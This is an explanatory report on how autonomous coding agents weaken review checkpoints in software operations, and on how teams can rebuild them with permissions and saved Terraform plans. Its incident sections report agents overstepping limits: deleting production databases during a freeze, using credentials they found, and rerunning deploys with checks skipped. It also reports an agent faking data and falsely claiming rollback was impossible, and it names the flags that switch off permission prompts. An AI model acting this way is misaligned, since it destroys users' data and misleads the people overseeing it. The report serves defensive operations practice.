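# How autonomous coding agents weaken review checkpoints in software operations, and how to rebuild them

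## How changes reach a live system and where people pause

Software operations is the work of running and changing computer systems while other people depend on them. A mistake that would take an afternoon to fix in a draft program can stop sales or destroy customers' records on a live system, so operations teams build review checkpoints into their routines. A review checkpoint is a point in a workflow where an action should stop until someone or something has checked it. A team might list its intended changes before making them, try a new version on a copy of the system, or rehearse a dangerous command before running it for real.

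Many of these checkpoints work only because a person stops, reads and decides. Coding agents are AI systems that work towards a goal set by a person over many steps, reading files, running commands and acting on the results. They can carry out the whole sequence without anyone stopping to review it. How much this matters depends on what the person was contributing, which is easiest to see by following one change from start to finish.

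### A gift message and a bigger server

Imagine an online shop that wants to let customers attach a gift message to an order. The orders database needs a new column to hold the message. The database server is also short of memory, so the team decides to resize it the same week. For now, people do everything by hand.

A developer at a shop writes a migration, a short script that changes the structure of a database, to add one column to the orders table. To resize the server, she also changes one value in the file that describes the shop's servers. The shop uses Terraform, a tool that reads a description of the machines and databases a company wants and makes the company's cloud account match it.

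Both edits go to code review, where a colleague reads them and approves them or asks for changes. Many teams set up their shared code store so that nobody can add an edit to the main version without approval.

The team then tries the change in staging, a copy of the system for trials. The migration finishes there in under a second, but it could take much longer in production, the live system that customers use. The staging table holds two thousand made-up orders, compared with forty million real ones in production, and some ways of adding a column force the database to rewrite every row. The shop can't take orders while that happens. The developer also does a dry run against production, using a mode of the migration tool that reports what it would do without changing anything.

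Terraform changes the server in two steps, plan and apply. To produce the plan, Terraform compares the written description with its state file, which records the real resources it manages, and lists the changes it would make. The shop's plan should end with a count of nothing to add, one to change and nothing to destroy. If the count is one to add and one to destroy, Terraform would delete the database server and build a new one, possibly with an empty disk. An operations engineer reads and approves the plan before anyone runs the apply step, which makes the changes.

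Afterwards the engineer watches the error rate and the number of orders per minute, ready to reverse the change. The team can shrink the server again in minutes, but removing the new column would delete every gift message that customers had typed in the meantime. An action's blast radius is how much of a system it can damage if it is wrong. For either half of the change, that is every order the shop takes.

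### Four things a pause supplied

Counting the review, the approval and the watch at the end, people paused three times. Between them, those pauses supplied four separate things.

1. *Someone read the proposal.* A person looked at this particular change, in the form in which it would run, before it ran. The engineer expects one change and no deletions, sees a deletion in the count, and stops. A click on "approve" without reading supplies nothing of the kind.

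2. *The reader brought knowledge the tool lacked.* The person knew something relevant that was nowhere in the tool's inputs. The shop's plan may be correct in every line, and the engineer may still refuse it because a television advertisement for the shop goes out at eight that evening.

3. *The reader could be a different person from the author.* The pause left room for someone who did not share the author's assumptions or interests. The developer takes it for granted that last night's backup worked. Her colleague does not, and checks. Where fraud is a worry, companies turn this possibility into a rule, segregation of duties: whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

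4. *There was time to cancel.* Between the moment people could see what was coming and the moment it became irreversible, there was an interval long enough for someone to act. The engineer approves the apply at four o'clock for half past. At ten past, a colleague finds that the backup failed and calls it off.

A checkpoint can provide some of the four without the others. A timer that delays every apply by half an hour gives people time to cancel even if nobody reads the plan, and a program can check every line of every plan without any information about the advertisement. Anyone replacing a human pause therefore has to account for each of the four separately.

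Some evidence suggests that coding agents commonly lack knowledge they need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. This figure is approximate because an AI model classified the reasons, and it is a little old because the data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

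Teams can move some of this knowledge into the tool. *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, Google's name for operations work), by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and two other Google engineers, gives the example of taking a group of machines out of service, which can be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk when regional traffic peaks. Their solution is an automatic risk check on every action an agent proposes, which considers the time of day, open incidents and other deployments under way. This should work for whatever a company already records in a form software can read. It might miss the shop's advertisement, which is in the marketing department's calendar or possibly not written down anywhere.

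### How a coding agent makes the same change

A language model only produces text. A coding agent is a model plus a program, called the harness, that runs the commands the model proposes and returns the output to it. The model uses that output to propose the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with dozens of actions chained together.

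Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to add the gift-message column, resize the database server and deploy both changes. The agent finds the existing migrations and writes a new one in the same style. It runs the tests, reads a failure, corrects the script and runs them again. It edits the server description, runs the plan, reads the output, runs the apply, and queries the production database to confirm that the column exists. Every step in the shop's written procedure may have taken place in the right order, but only the agent that wrote the change read the plan.

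An agent on a developer's machine usually works with that developer's credentials, the passwords and keys that prove the developer's identity to other systems. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The agent can alter the production database if the laptop holds a key that allows it, and it may be able to approve its own changes if the developer's account can approve changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out at Google, where an agent must have an identity distinct from any human's and receive access only when a task needs it. They warn that otherwise a single bad prompt could bring down the company's global infrastructure. Google builds its own control systems, though, while a small company starts with whatever credentials are already on the developer's laptop.

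The makers of coding agents built in a pause of their own, the permission prompt, in which the agent's software asks the user before it runs an action. Claude Code once asked by default before every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* conceded that this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away, and it introduced an automated reviewer as an alternative. An automated reviewer is a program, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its paid plans would start with the automated reviewer switched on. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes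 changes to production infrastructure. The shop's apply is such a change, and the developer has to remember the advice.

Users also have less time to cancel. They can press Escape to cancel a running command, but this helps only if someone is watching and the command is slow. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore it later, but Anthropic notes that it can't do this for actions on databases or deployments. The developer at the shop can therefore undo the agent's edit to the migration script, but can't use a snapshot to reverse the migration itself.

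### How long agents work unattended

The best public measurements of real use are already dated. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds between starting and stopping. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. At that time, Claude Code still asked the user about every action unless told not to.

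By late 2026, agent runs lasting hours were common enough for companies to plan around them. Anthropic describes leaving agents running for hours on large tasks, and names the self-driving company Nuro as a customer whose research agents work overnight and have finished code ready for review by morning. In November, Martin (2026) reported a longer run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. A team of 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with no researcher steering. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. Few operations teams would have these precautions in place around a live database.

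Some agents no longer need a person to start them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to build agents that sleep until a timer or an outside event wakes them, do some work, save their notes and go back to sleep. Such an agent at the shop could wake at three in the morning on a low-memory alert and resize the server with nobody at a keyboard.

Agents that work for long stretches may still need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures from November showing that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour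 research tasks without human help. These figures suggest that people still contribute partway through long tasks, though they cover research and should not be read as success rates for work on production systems.

Vendors have reason to treat a stop as a defect. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing the work, and suggests this instruction to prevent it: "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." The instruction is sensible for a long coding job. But in the shop's case the unfinished work is the apply, and a stop just before it might be someone's only chance to read the plan.

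Even an absence of a few minutes can matter. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking an agent to find out why a scrollbar had appeared on a web page, then leaving the room. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on his machine. This did no harm, but he had not asked the agent to do it and had not thought it could.

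### Whether the pauses were working before

Agents may have removed working safeguards, or many of the safeguards may have already stopped working and agents only make this visible.

The permission prompt is the clearest case for the second view. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people who must click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure alone does not prove inattention because, as Anthropic itself says, most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default when it published the figure.

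But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. Some of those rejections must be about taste or approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangers. It does show that people read and disagree when the question is substantial and doesn't come up constantly. The shop's engineer, with one Terraform plan to approve, is in much the same position.

An agent could weaken her review without skipping any checkpoint, by sending her forty plans a day. Anthropic has published a report from the payments company Stripe that Anthropic's Fable 5 model made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. No reviewer could read code that fast. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that human code review cannot keep pace with machine-written code. They regard human approval of an agent's actions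 as a fallback for when a safety check fails, or as a short-lived stage while people learn to trust the automatic checks. The two views are compatible, because a checkpoint that is sound when people do the work can become a formality when an agent does it much faster.

Four kinds of evidence help show which of the two has happened at a given checkpoint. Incident reports describe in detail how a checkpoint failed, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody writes them about uneventful days. Measurements of agents in use do give rates, but they come largely from the companies that sell the agents, each of which sees only its own product. Research on change approval compares how teams of people approve changes with their change fail rate, the share of changes to production that cause a failure needing repair. Most of this research predates agents, so applying it to them needs justification.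 Older automation failures, in which an ordinary script ran faster than anyone could stop it, are the best test of whether a checkpoint was weak to begin with, because no language model was involved.

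## Sorting checkpoints by what holds them in place

Under the shop's procedure, an operations engineer approves the Terraform plan before anyone runs the apply. The cloud account may enforce this rule, so that an apply without her approval fails, or people may follow it only out of habit. While people did the work, nobody had to know which, because the developer knew the rule and had no wish to break it. Once an agent works with the developer's credentials, the shop does have to know. It can find out by asking, for each checkpoint, whether the agent could complete the action with its current credentials and without anyone else acting.

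### Five things that can hold a checkpoint

Some checkpoints are held in place by *an instruction*, a written or spoken statement that the action must wait. It might be a line in the procedure, a rule in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, or a message announcing a change freeze (a period when nobody may change the system without special permission). The agent is still able to complete the action, so the checkpoint works only if the agent reads the instruction, understands it as its author did, and obeys it.

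Some checkpoints are held in place by an interface, such as a dialog that reads "Are you sure?" or a tool that makes the user type a database's name before deleting it. The agent can complete the action if it can supply the answer or run the command in a mode that skips the prompt.

*Permissions* let the system that would carry out an action block it based on which login requests it. If the agent's database login can't drop tables, the agent can't drop one, however well it justifies doing so. Permissions work only if the agent can't access a login with more privileges. They also don't replace a reviewer, because they block sensible drops as well as disastrous ones.

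A *second-party* checkpoint requires approval from another person or program. The agent can ask for this approval but can't give it, because it doesn't have the other party's credentials.

*A delay* makes the action wait for a set time before it takes effect. It holds only until the timer runs out, and only if the agent can't shorten it. A delay is useful if somebody hears about the pending action in time to cancel it.

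### Taking the inventory

An afternoon is probably enough for a small company to do this:

1. List the actions that change or delete something on the live system, starting with those that would be hardest to undo. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026), a study of reported failures of coding agents, found that tasks of this kind accounted for the vast majority of severe incidents, while read-only tasks were comparatively safe.
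2. For each action, write down every pause that should come before it. Ask the people who do the work, since some pauses are habits that nobody recorded.
3. List every credential the agent could use, including any it could find.
4. Ask the test question and note what really holds the checkpoint. Ask it about the action, not the step. An agent that can't merge code may still be able to copy it straight to the server.
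5. Using the agent's own identity, try the action on something nobody needs. A refusal from the system is evidence, and a policy document isn't.
6. Repeat this whenever the agent gets a new credential or starts running in a new place.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because people tend to count only the credentials they meant to give the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. It found secrets that the agent and every program it started could read, and credentials that allowed far more than the task needed and stayed valid far longer than necessary. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

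Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested what agents do with a credential they come across. They gave small open models a limited login to a made-up shop's databases and left an administrator's password in a table of application settings. Agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent's job was to change the structure of the orders data by adding a currency field, which its own login didn't allow. Adding the gift-message column is the same sort of job.

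When asked to remove an unused audit log, the agents never found the password. In 127 of 288 trials they instead guessed at logins with more privileges, such as "admin" and "root", and the databases refused every guess. Frontier models may behave better than these small ones, but the inventory should still count a password in a readable file as one the agent has. That is separate from whether the agent is allowed to use it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores agents on the rule that neither finding someone's credential nor being told to "do whatever it takes" gives them permission to use it.

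### Why interface checkpoints are weak

The people who build a tool usually have to provide a way to skip its questions. Software teams run many commands from pipelines, which are programs that test and release software automatically. Nobody is at a keyboard to respond, so a tool that always waited for a typed answer would hang. Terraform, for example, prompts the user to type "yes" before an apply, but its `-auto-approve` option skips the question.

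An agent runs commands as a pipeline does, so it may treat the option to skip confirmation as the ordinary way to get the job done. Without that option, the agent can type "yes" itself. Typing a confirmation makes a hurried person slow down and look at what they are typing, but it has no comparable effect on a program that generates text.

The agent's own permission prompts are harder for it to get past, because the harness issues them and the model can't answer them. But agents also have to run in pipelines, so their makers provide modes without prompts. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran four coding agents unattended and recorded the option that turned off the prompts in each. For Claude Code it was `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and for Google's Gemini CLI it was `--yolo`. The option for OpenAI's Codex CLI also removed the tool's sandbox. Whoever starts the agent chooses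 the mode, which then applies to every action in the session, including those nobody anticipated.

A dialog can still be worth having if the action stops when nobody answers, which is the behaviour to look for in the inventory. Claude Code, for example, ends the process when its automated reviewer keeps blocking actions in a session with no user to ask.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for people who run software businesses called SaaStr, was building an app on Replit. Replit is a service where the user describes the software and an AI agent writes and runs it. On 18 July, during a code freeze, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's production database. Most of what the public knows about this comes from Lemkin, and some of it only from the agent.

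The fullest account comes from Lemkin's company, SaaStr. It reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) also quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings, but there he is complaining that the agent filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people. He also accused it of covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

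The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and by 19 July he had reported that it worked. The Stack quoted Replit's documentation, which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The agent's false statement was itself dangerous, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

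Fortune reports that, when questioned, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible account that may be wrong, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He also acknowledged the complaints about the freeze. The statements Fortune quotes don't cover the number of records, the eleven warnings or the agent's reasons. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* still uses "reportedly" for the deletion, the repeated instructions and the fabricated test results.

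heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains how a development agent could reach live data at all: Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production. The inventory question would have found this on any day of the project. The agent could delete the production database with no one else acting, and only Lemkin's instructions stood in the way.

Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the user can discuss the project without the agent changing it. The separation was in beta at first. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app has its own production database, separate from the development one. If the agent in development has no access to the production database, permissions now block the changes that Lemkin tried to prevent with instructions in capital letters.

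On 20 July Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze on Replit, and he reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would fix this. That doubt seems right, because a user in the ordinary mode can still only tell the agent not to make changes.

Instructions do sometimes work. Kaya and colleagues tested a freeze by telling the agent to change nothing until Monday and only report how many orders customers had cancelled. In 324 trials with the databases' default access, no agent destroyed any of the protected rows. But that task required no changes, whereas Lemkin's agent was more than a week into building an app and had been expected to make changes for most of that time.

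### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which gives a better idea of what commonly goes wrong than one famous case can. Past entries include an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations against a production database. The company has published several examples adapted from the log:

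- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
- An agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, and the job could have been someone else's.
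- A deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic distinguishes two causes that are easily confused. In an overeager action, the agent understands the user's goal but pursues it in a way the user didn't authorise, such as using a credential it found. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius. It may think a shared resource is only for tests, or that someone else's branch is its own.

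An instruction like "never touch production without asking" might restrain an overeager agent, which knows that it is touching production, but it won't restrain an agent that believes it is in staging. Permissions stop both, because they apply regardless of what the agent believes. Some cases combine the two problems. In April 2026, an agent doing a staging task for the company PocketOS found an over-broad token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database.

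Better instructions might prevent some of these incidents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) identifies underspecified instructions as a core cause of destructive actions on production systems, and "cancel my job" is a fair example. But people will keep giving short instructions, because an agent saves them little work if they have to specify every target.

### How often agents overstep in controlled tests

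Anthropic's log doesn't include rates, but several research groups have tried to measure them by giving agents ordinary, harmless requests in a test environment and checking what else the agents did.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changed something or read from a place listed as sensitive. In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted the passwords.

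The researchers built 500 such scenarios and made about 7,500 runs with permission prompts off. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model inside it. The harness mattered more than the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. The automatic scoring was somewhat harsh. When people checked a sample of 50 runs, they found that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, but that the scoring had missed no cases of overstepping.

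The same group tested whether telling an agent what it may do keeps it from overstepping. They used 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether a paragraph stated the permitted scope. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 15.8% and 3.9%. In the full set of scenarios, where other features also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope probably helps, but the effect may be much smaller than in the paired scenarios.

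Dhuri compared an instruction with enforcement more directly. Three agents faced boundaries such as a destructive admin command, with an over-privileged token in a nearby file. Only some runs included a written rules file, and a program in front of the service blocked forbidden requests. The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the program blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol made no attempts, which is encouraging for current frontier models. With 15 runs for each condition at each boundary, the experiment was too small to determine whether the rules file made a difference.

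The experiment did show that agents can interpret the same sentence very differently. The rules file required a safeguard against repeated requests on "any handler that can be retried", and also required agents to do exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the safeguard where the tasks hadn't specified it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores in that part of the experiment changed by less than 2.5 points.

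Other tests report higher rates, partly because they were designed to find failures. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, with a range from 4.8% to 57.2%. Its method steers each agent towards scenarios that have already triggered such behaviour and adds small nudges to the requests or files. The result shows how easily a search can find failures, not how often they occur in ordinary work. OpenHands had the highest rate in this test and the lowest in the group's earlier one, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose an agent.

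The kind of task matters as well. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) gave agents routine programming jobs and measured how often files disappeared without anyone asking. This happened in at most 0.5% of cases when the job was to write code, but in 8% to 24% when it was to move or delete files, for two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the contrast still suggests giving more attention to the clean-up jobs on the list than to the coding ones.

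The database experiment also showed that a permission that blocks one command may not protect the data from another. Kaya and colleagues asked agents to free up disk space, using a login that could delete rows but couldn't empty or drop a whole table. After the database refused the larger command, the agent deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. When testing a checkpoint in step 5, it is worth trying other commands that would have the same effect.

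These figures don't estimate the shop's own failure rate, because most of the scenarios contain a deliberate trap, and everyday work has fewer traps and more tasks. But a checkpoint that relies on the agent's good behaviour will sometimes fail. Whether the shop can tolerate those failures depends on how much damage the action behind the checkpoint could do.

### The shop's inventory

Suppose the agent runs on the developer's laptop with her accounts. Her cloud key can change the production servers, and her own database login can only read. The shop's list might look like this:

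| Checkpoint | What really holds it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reviews code before it joins the main version | A second party: the code store won't accept the author's own approval | Holds for the main version, but the cloud key lets the agent copy unreviewed code to the live servers |
| The team tries a migration in staging and does a dry run | An instruction | Fails: the production database accepts a migration that nobody has tried |
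| Terraform asks for a typed "yes" before the apply | An interface | Fails: the agent can type it or skip it |
| The operations engineer approves the plan | An instruction | Fails: the cloud key can run the apply without her |
| The agent's software asks before running a command | An interface, outside the model's control | Holds while prompts are on and the developer is reading them; absent if she starts the session with them off |
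| Nobody changes production in the week before Christmas | An instruction, posted in the team's chat | Fails: every credential works as usual that week |
| The developer's database login can only read | Permissions | Fails: an old settings file in the project contains the administrator's password |
| The cloud provider keeps a deleted backup for seven days | A delay that nobody at the shop can shorten | Holds for seven days, if someone sees the deletion notice |

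The engineer's approval is the entry most likely to surprise the team, because a second person does read the plan and everyone there would call it a second-party checkpoint. But Terraform doesn't require her approval. She says "go ahead" in the chat, and the developer runs the apply with a key that would have worked without it. The Christmas freeze has the same problem. It would hold if the shop removed the key's permission to change production for the week and let only someone whose credentials aren't on the laptop restore that permission.

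The database login is the easiest to repair. The shop has to change the administrator's password and keep the new one off the laptop. Deleting the old settings file isn't enough, because the code store keeps earlier versions of every file and the agent can read those too. After the password change, the developer should ask the agent to add a column to a spare table in production and check that the database rejects the change.

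## Keeping the plan separate from the apply

At the shop, the developer's key can run the apply whether or not the operations engineer has approved the plan. Terraform can close that gap by saving a plan to a file and later applying exactly that plan. Using this well requires knowing what Terraform computes a plan from. In February 2026 an agent replaced a state file and then ran a command that deleted a live database. The same command would probably have been harmless earlier that evening, before it replaced the file.

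### How Terraform works out a plan

Terraform works from the configuration (the team's written description of what it wants), the real resources in the cloud account, and the state file that connects the two. The file's main purpose is to store these connections, called bindings, according to *State* in the manual from HashiCorp, which makes Terraform. For example, a binding might record that `orders` in the configuration is the database with the cloud ID `db-7f3a`.

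HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early Terraform prototypes used tags on resources instead of a state file, but some resources and some cloud providers don't support tags.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the real resources it already manages and updates its record of their settings.
2. It compares the configuration with that record.
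3. It proposes the actions that would make the real resources match the configuration.

The proposal for each resource depends on where Terraform finds it:

| In the configuration? | In the state file? | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create it |
| No | Yes | Destroy it |
| Yes, with different settings | Yes | Change it in place or, if the provider can't do that, destroy it and create a replacement |
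| Yes, with the same settings | Yes | None |
| No | No | None, even if it exists |

Terraform can't detect a resource in the cloud account that is missing from its state file. If the state file is empty, its plan is to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running. If Terraform is using the wrong state file, its plan is to change or destroy whatever that file lists. Terraform can't detect the mistake in either case.

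Users can also skip the first step with the option `-refresh=false`. HashiCorp notes that larger users rely on it heavily because reading every resource takes too long. But according to the plan command's manual page, the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Reviewers should know whether a plan's author used this option.

### Saved plans and the confirmation prompt

On its own, `terraform plan` prints what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, which can't be applied. With `-out=tfplan`, it also saves the plan to a file named `tfplan`. The file contains the planned actions, the state they start from, a full copy of the configuration and the options used. People can't read the file directly, but `terraform show` can print it as text, or as JSON for other programs to process.

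Saved plans can also contain passwords in plain text, even those that Terraform hides on the screen. If the agent can read the plan file, those passwords belong in the inventory of the agent's credentials.

Whether Terraform asks for confirmation depends on the command, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* and HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explain:

| Command | What Terraform does |
|---|---|
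| `terraform apply` | Makes a new plan, shows it and waits for a typed "yes" |
| `terraform apply -auto-approve` | Makes a new plan and carries it out without asking |
| `terraform apply -input=false` | Makes a new plan, can't ask about it, and stops with an error |
| `terraform apply tfplan` | Carries out the saved plan without asking |
| `terraform destroy` | Makes a plan to delete everything in the state file and waits for a typed "yes" |

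Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt because it treats passing the file as approval. That is reasonable if a person has read the file. But an agent can save a plan and apply it in two consecutive commands without using any option that looks dangerous, so a filter that searches the agent's commands for `-auto-approve` would miss this.

### Why Terraform refuses a stale plan

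Each state file has a lineage, which is a permanent identifier that Terraform assigns when it creates the state, and a serial, which is a number that rises each time Terraform saves a new version. A saved plan records both, according to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and requires both to match exactly.

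Suppose the shop's engineer approves a plan based on serial 212. A colleague then applies a different change, which raises the serial to 213. Terraform rejects the engineer's plan with the message "Saved plan is stale", and somebody has to make a new one.

The comparison covers only Terraform's own record. If someone resizes the database through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 212 and the old plan still passes. The evening's television advertisement doesn't change the serial either. The comparison also doesn't protect anyone who runs `terraform apply` or `terraform destroy` without a saved plan, because Terraform then makes a fresh plan from whatever state file it finds.

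### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. He published a timeline of the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) and added details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-management company Rootly. Both accounts are his own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* still describes the events as reported.

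Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the Terraform project that ran the course platform. He overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 pm on Thursday 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run the plan and then the apply. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. He had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so the plan included building the whole course platform again. He noticed the number, but he had switched off the agent's permission prompts, and the apply was already running while he worked out why the list was so long. He cancelled the apply partway through, but it had already created some duplicate resources in the account.

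He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, from the other computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one.

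The agent was still deleting duplicates when it said, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It reasoned that Terraform had created these resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. The state file, which should have listed only the duplicates before the swap, now listed the course platform, so at about 11 pm Terraform deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

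The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in the `courses_answer` table alone. AWS had made its nightly backup at 2 am, but the deletion had removed the backups too. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. They used it to restore the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

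Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had treated plan, apply and destroy as jobs he could delegate, and had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. His taking the blame seems fair, since he also rejected the agent's advice and watched it run the command. But the agent had made the swap, and its reason for using destroy no longer applied by the time it acted. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run destroy.

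### Which safeguards would have stopped the loss

*Shared remote state* would have prevented the sequence from starting. Grigorev thought his state file was already in S3, AWS's file storage, but he only moved it there afterwards. If it had been there, the first plan would have listed five or six additions, and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. Swapping the file would also have been harder, because Terraform won't overwrite remote state with a file that has a different lineage or a lower serial unless someone uses `-force`, according to HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*.

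Shared state doesn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, though. The state file would have listed the course platform and the new website, so a destroy meant for the website would have deleted both.

Other teams have the same weakness. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compared 2,645 pairs of proposed Terraform changes, each pairing one that involved an agent with one apparently written by a person. It checked for six design problems and found that 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the people's introduced at least one. The most common were a missing remote state and too many resources in a single file. Agents don't seem to make these mistakes more often than people, but they can act on a flawed setup much faster.

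Reading the destroy plan before the apply could start would almost certainly have stopped the deletion, because the plan would have named the production database and Grigorev knew the project well. He spotted the problem in the first plan, but too late to stop all of it. Before the destroy, he had only the agent's explanation of why its method was cleaner, which named no resources.

*Deletion protection* comes in two forms, and Grigorev has since enabled both. AWS's own setting blocks the deletion of a database. It would have saved the data, though probably not the servers and load balancers around it. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that the setting is on by default for databases created through its website, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform. Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the setting off, so an agent whose deletion is refused could do that and retry.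 The protection is therefore reliable only if the agent's login lacks permission to change the setting.

The other form is `prevent_destroy`, a line in the Terraform configuration that makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource it protects. A `terraform destroy` then fails, which would have saved the whole platform. However, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, the rule stops working if someone removes the resource's configuration, because that removes the rule too.

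*Backups outside Terraform* would have made the data recoverable without AWS's help, though they wouldn't have prevented the outage. When someone deletes a database and doesn't choose to keep its automated backups, AWS deletes those stored in the same region. Manual snapshots and copies in another region survive. AWS says its support staff may be able to recover a database for up to six days after deletion, and Grigorev depended on this. A separate copy made at 2 am would have been missing up to 21 hours of homework when the database was deleted.

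Grigorev now exports backups to separate storage. Each night, a program also restores the latest automated backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it to check that both the backup and the restore work. The separate copies still need protection, because an agent with full access to the account could delete them too.

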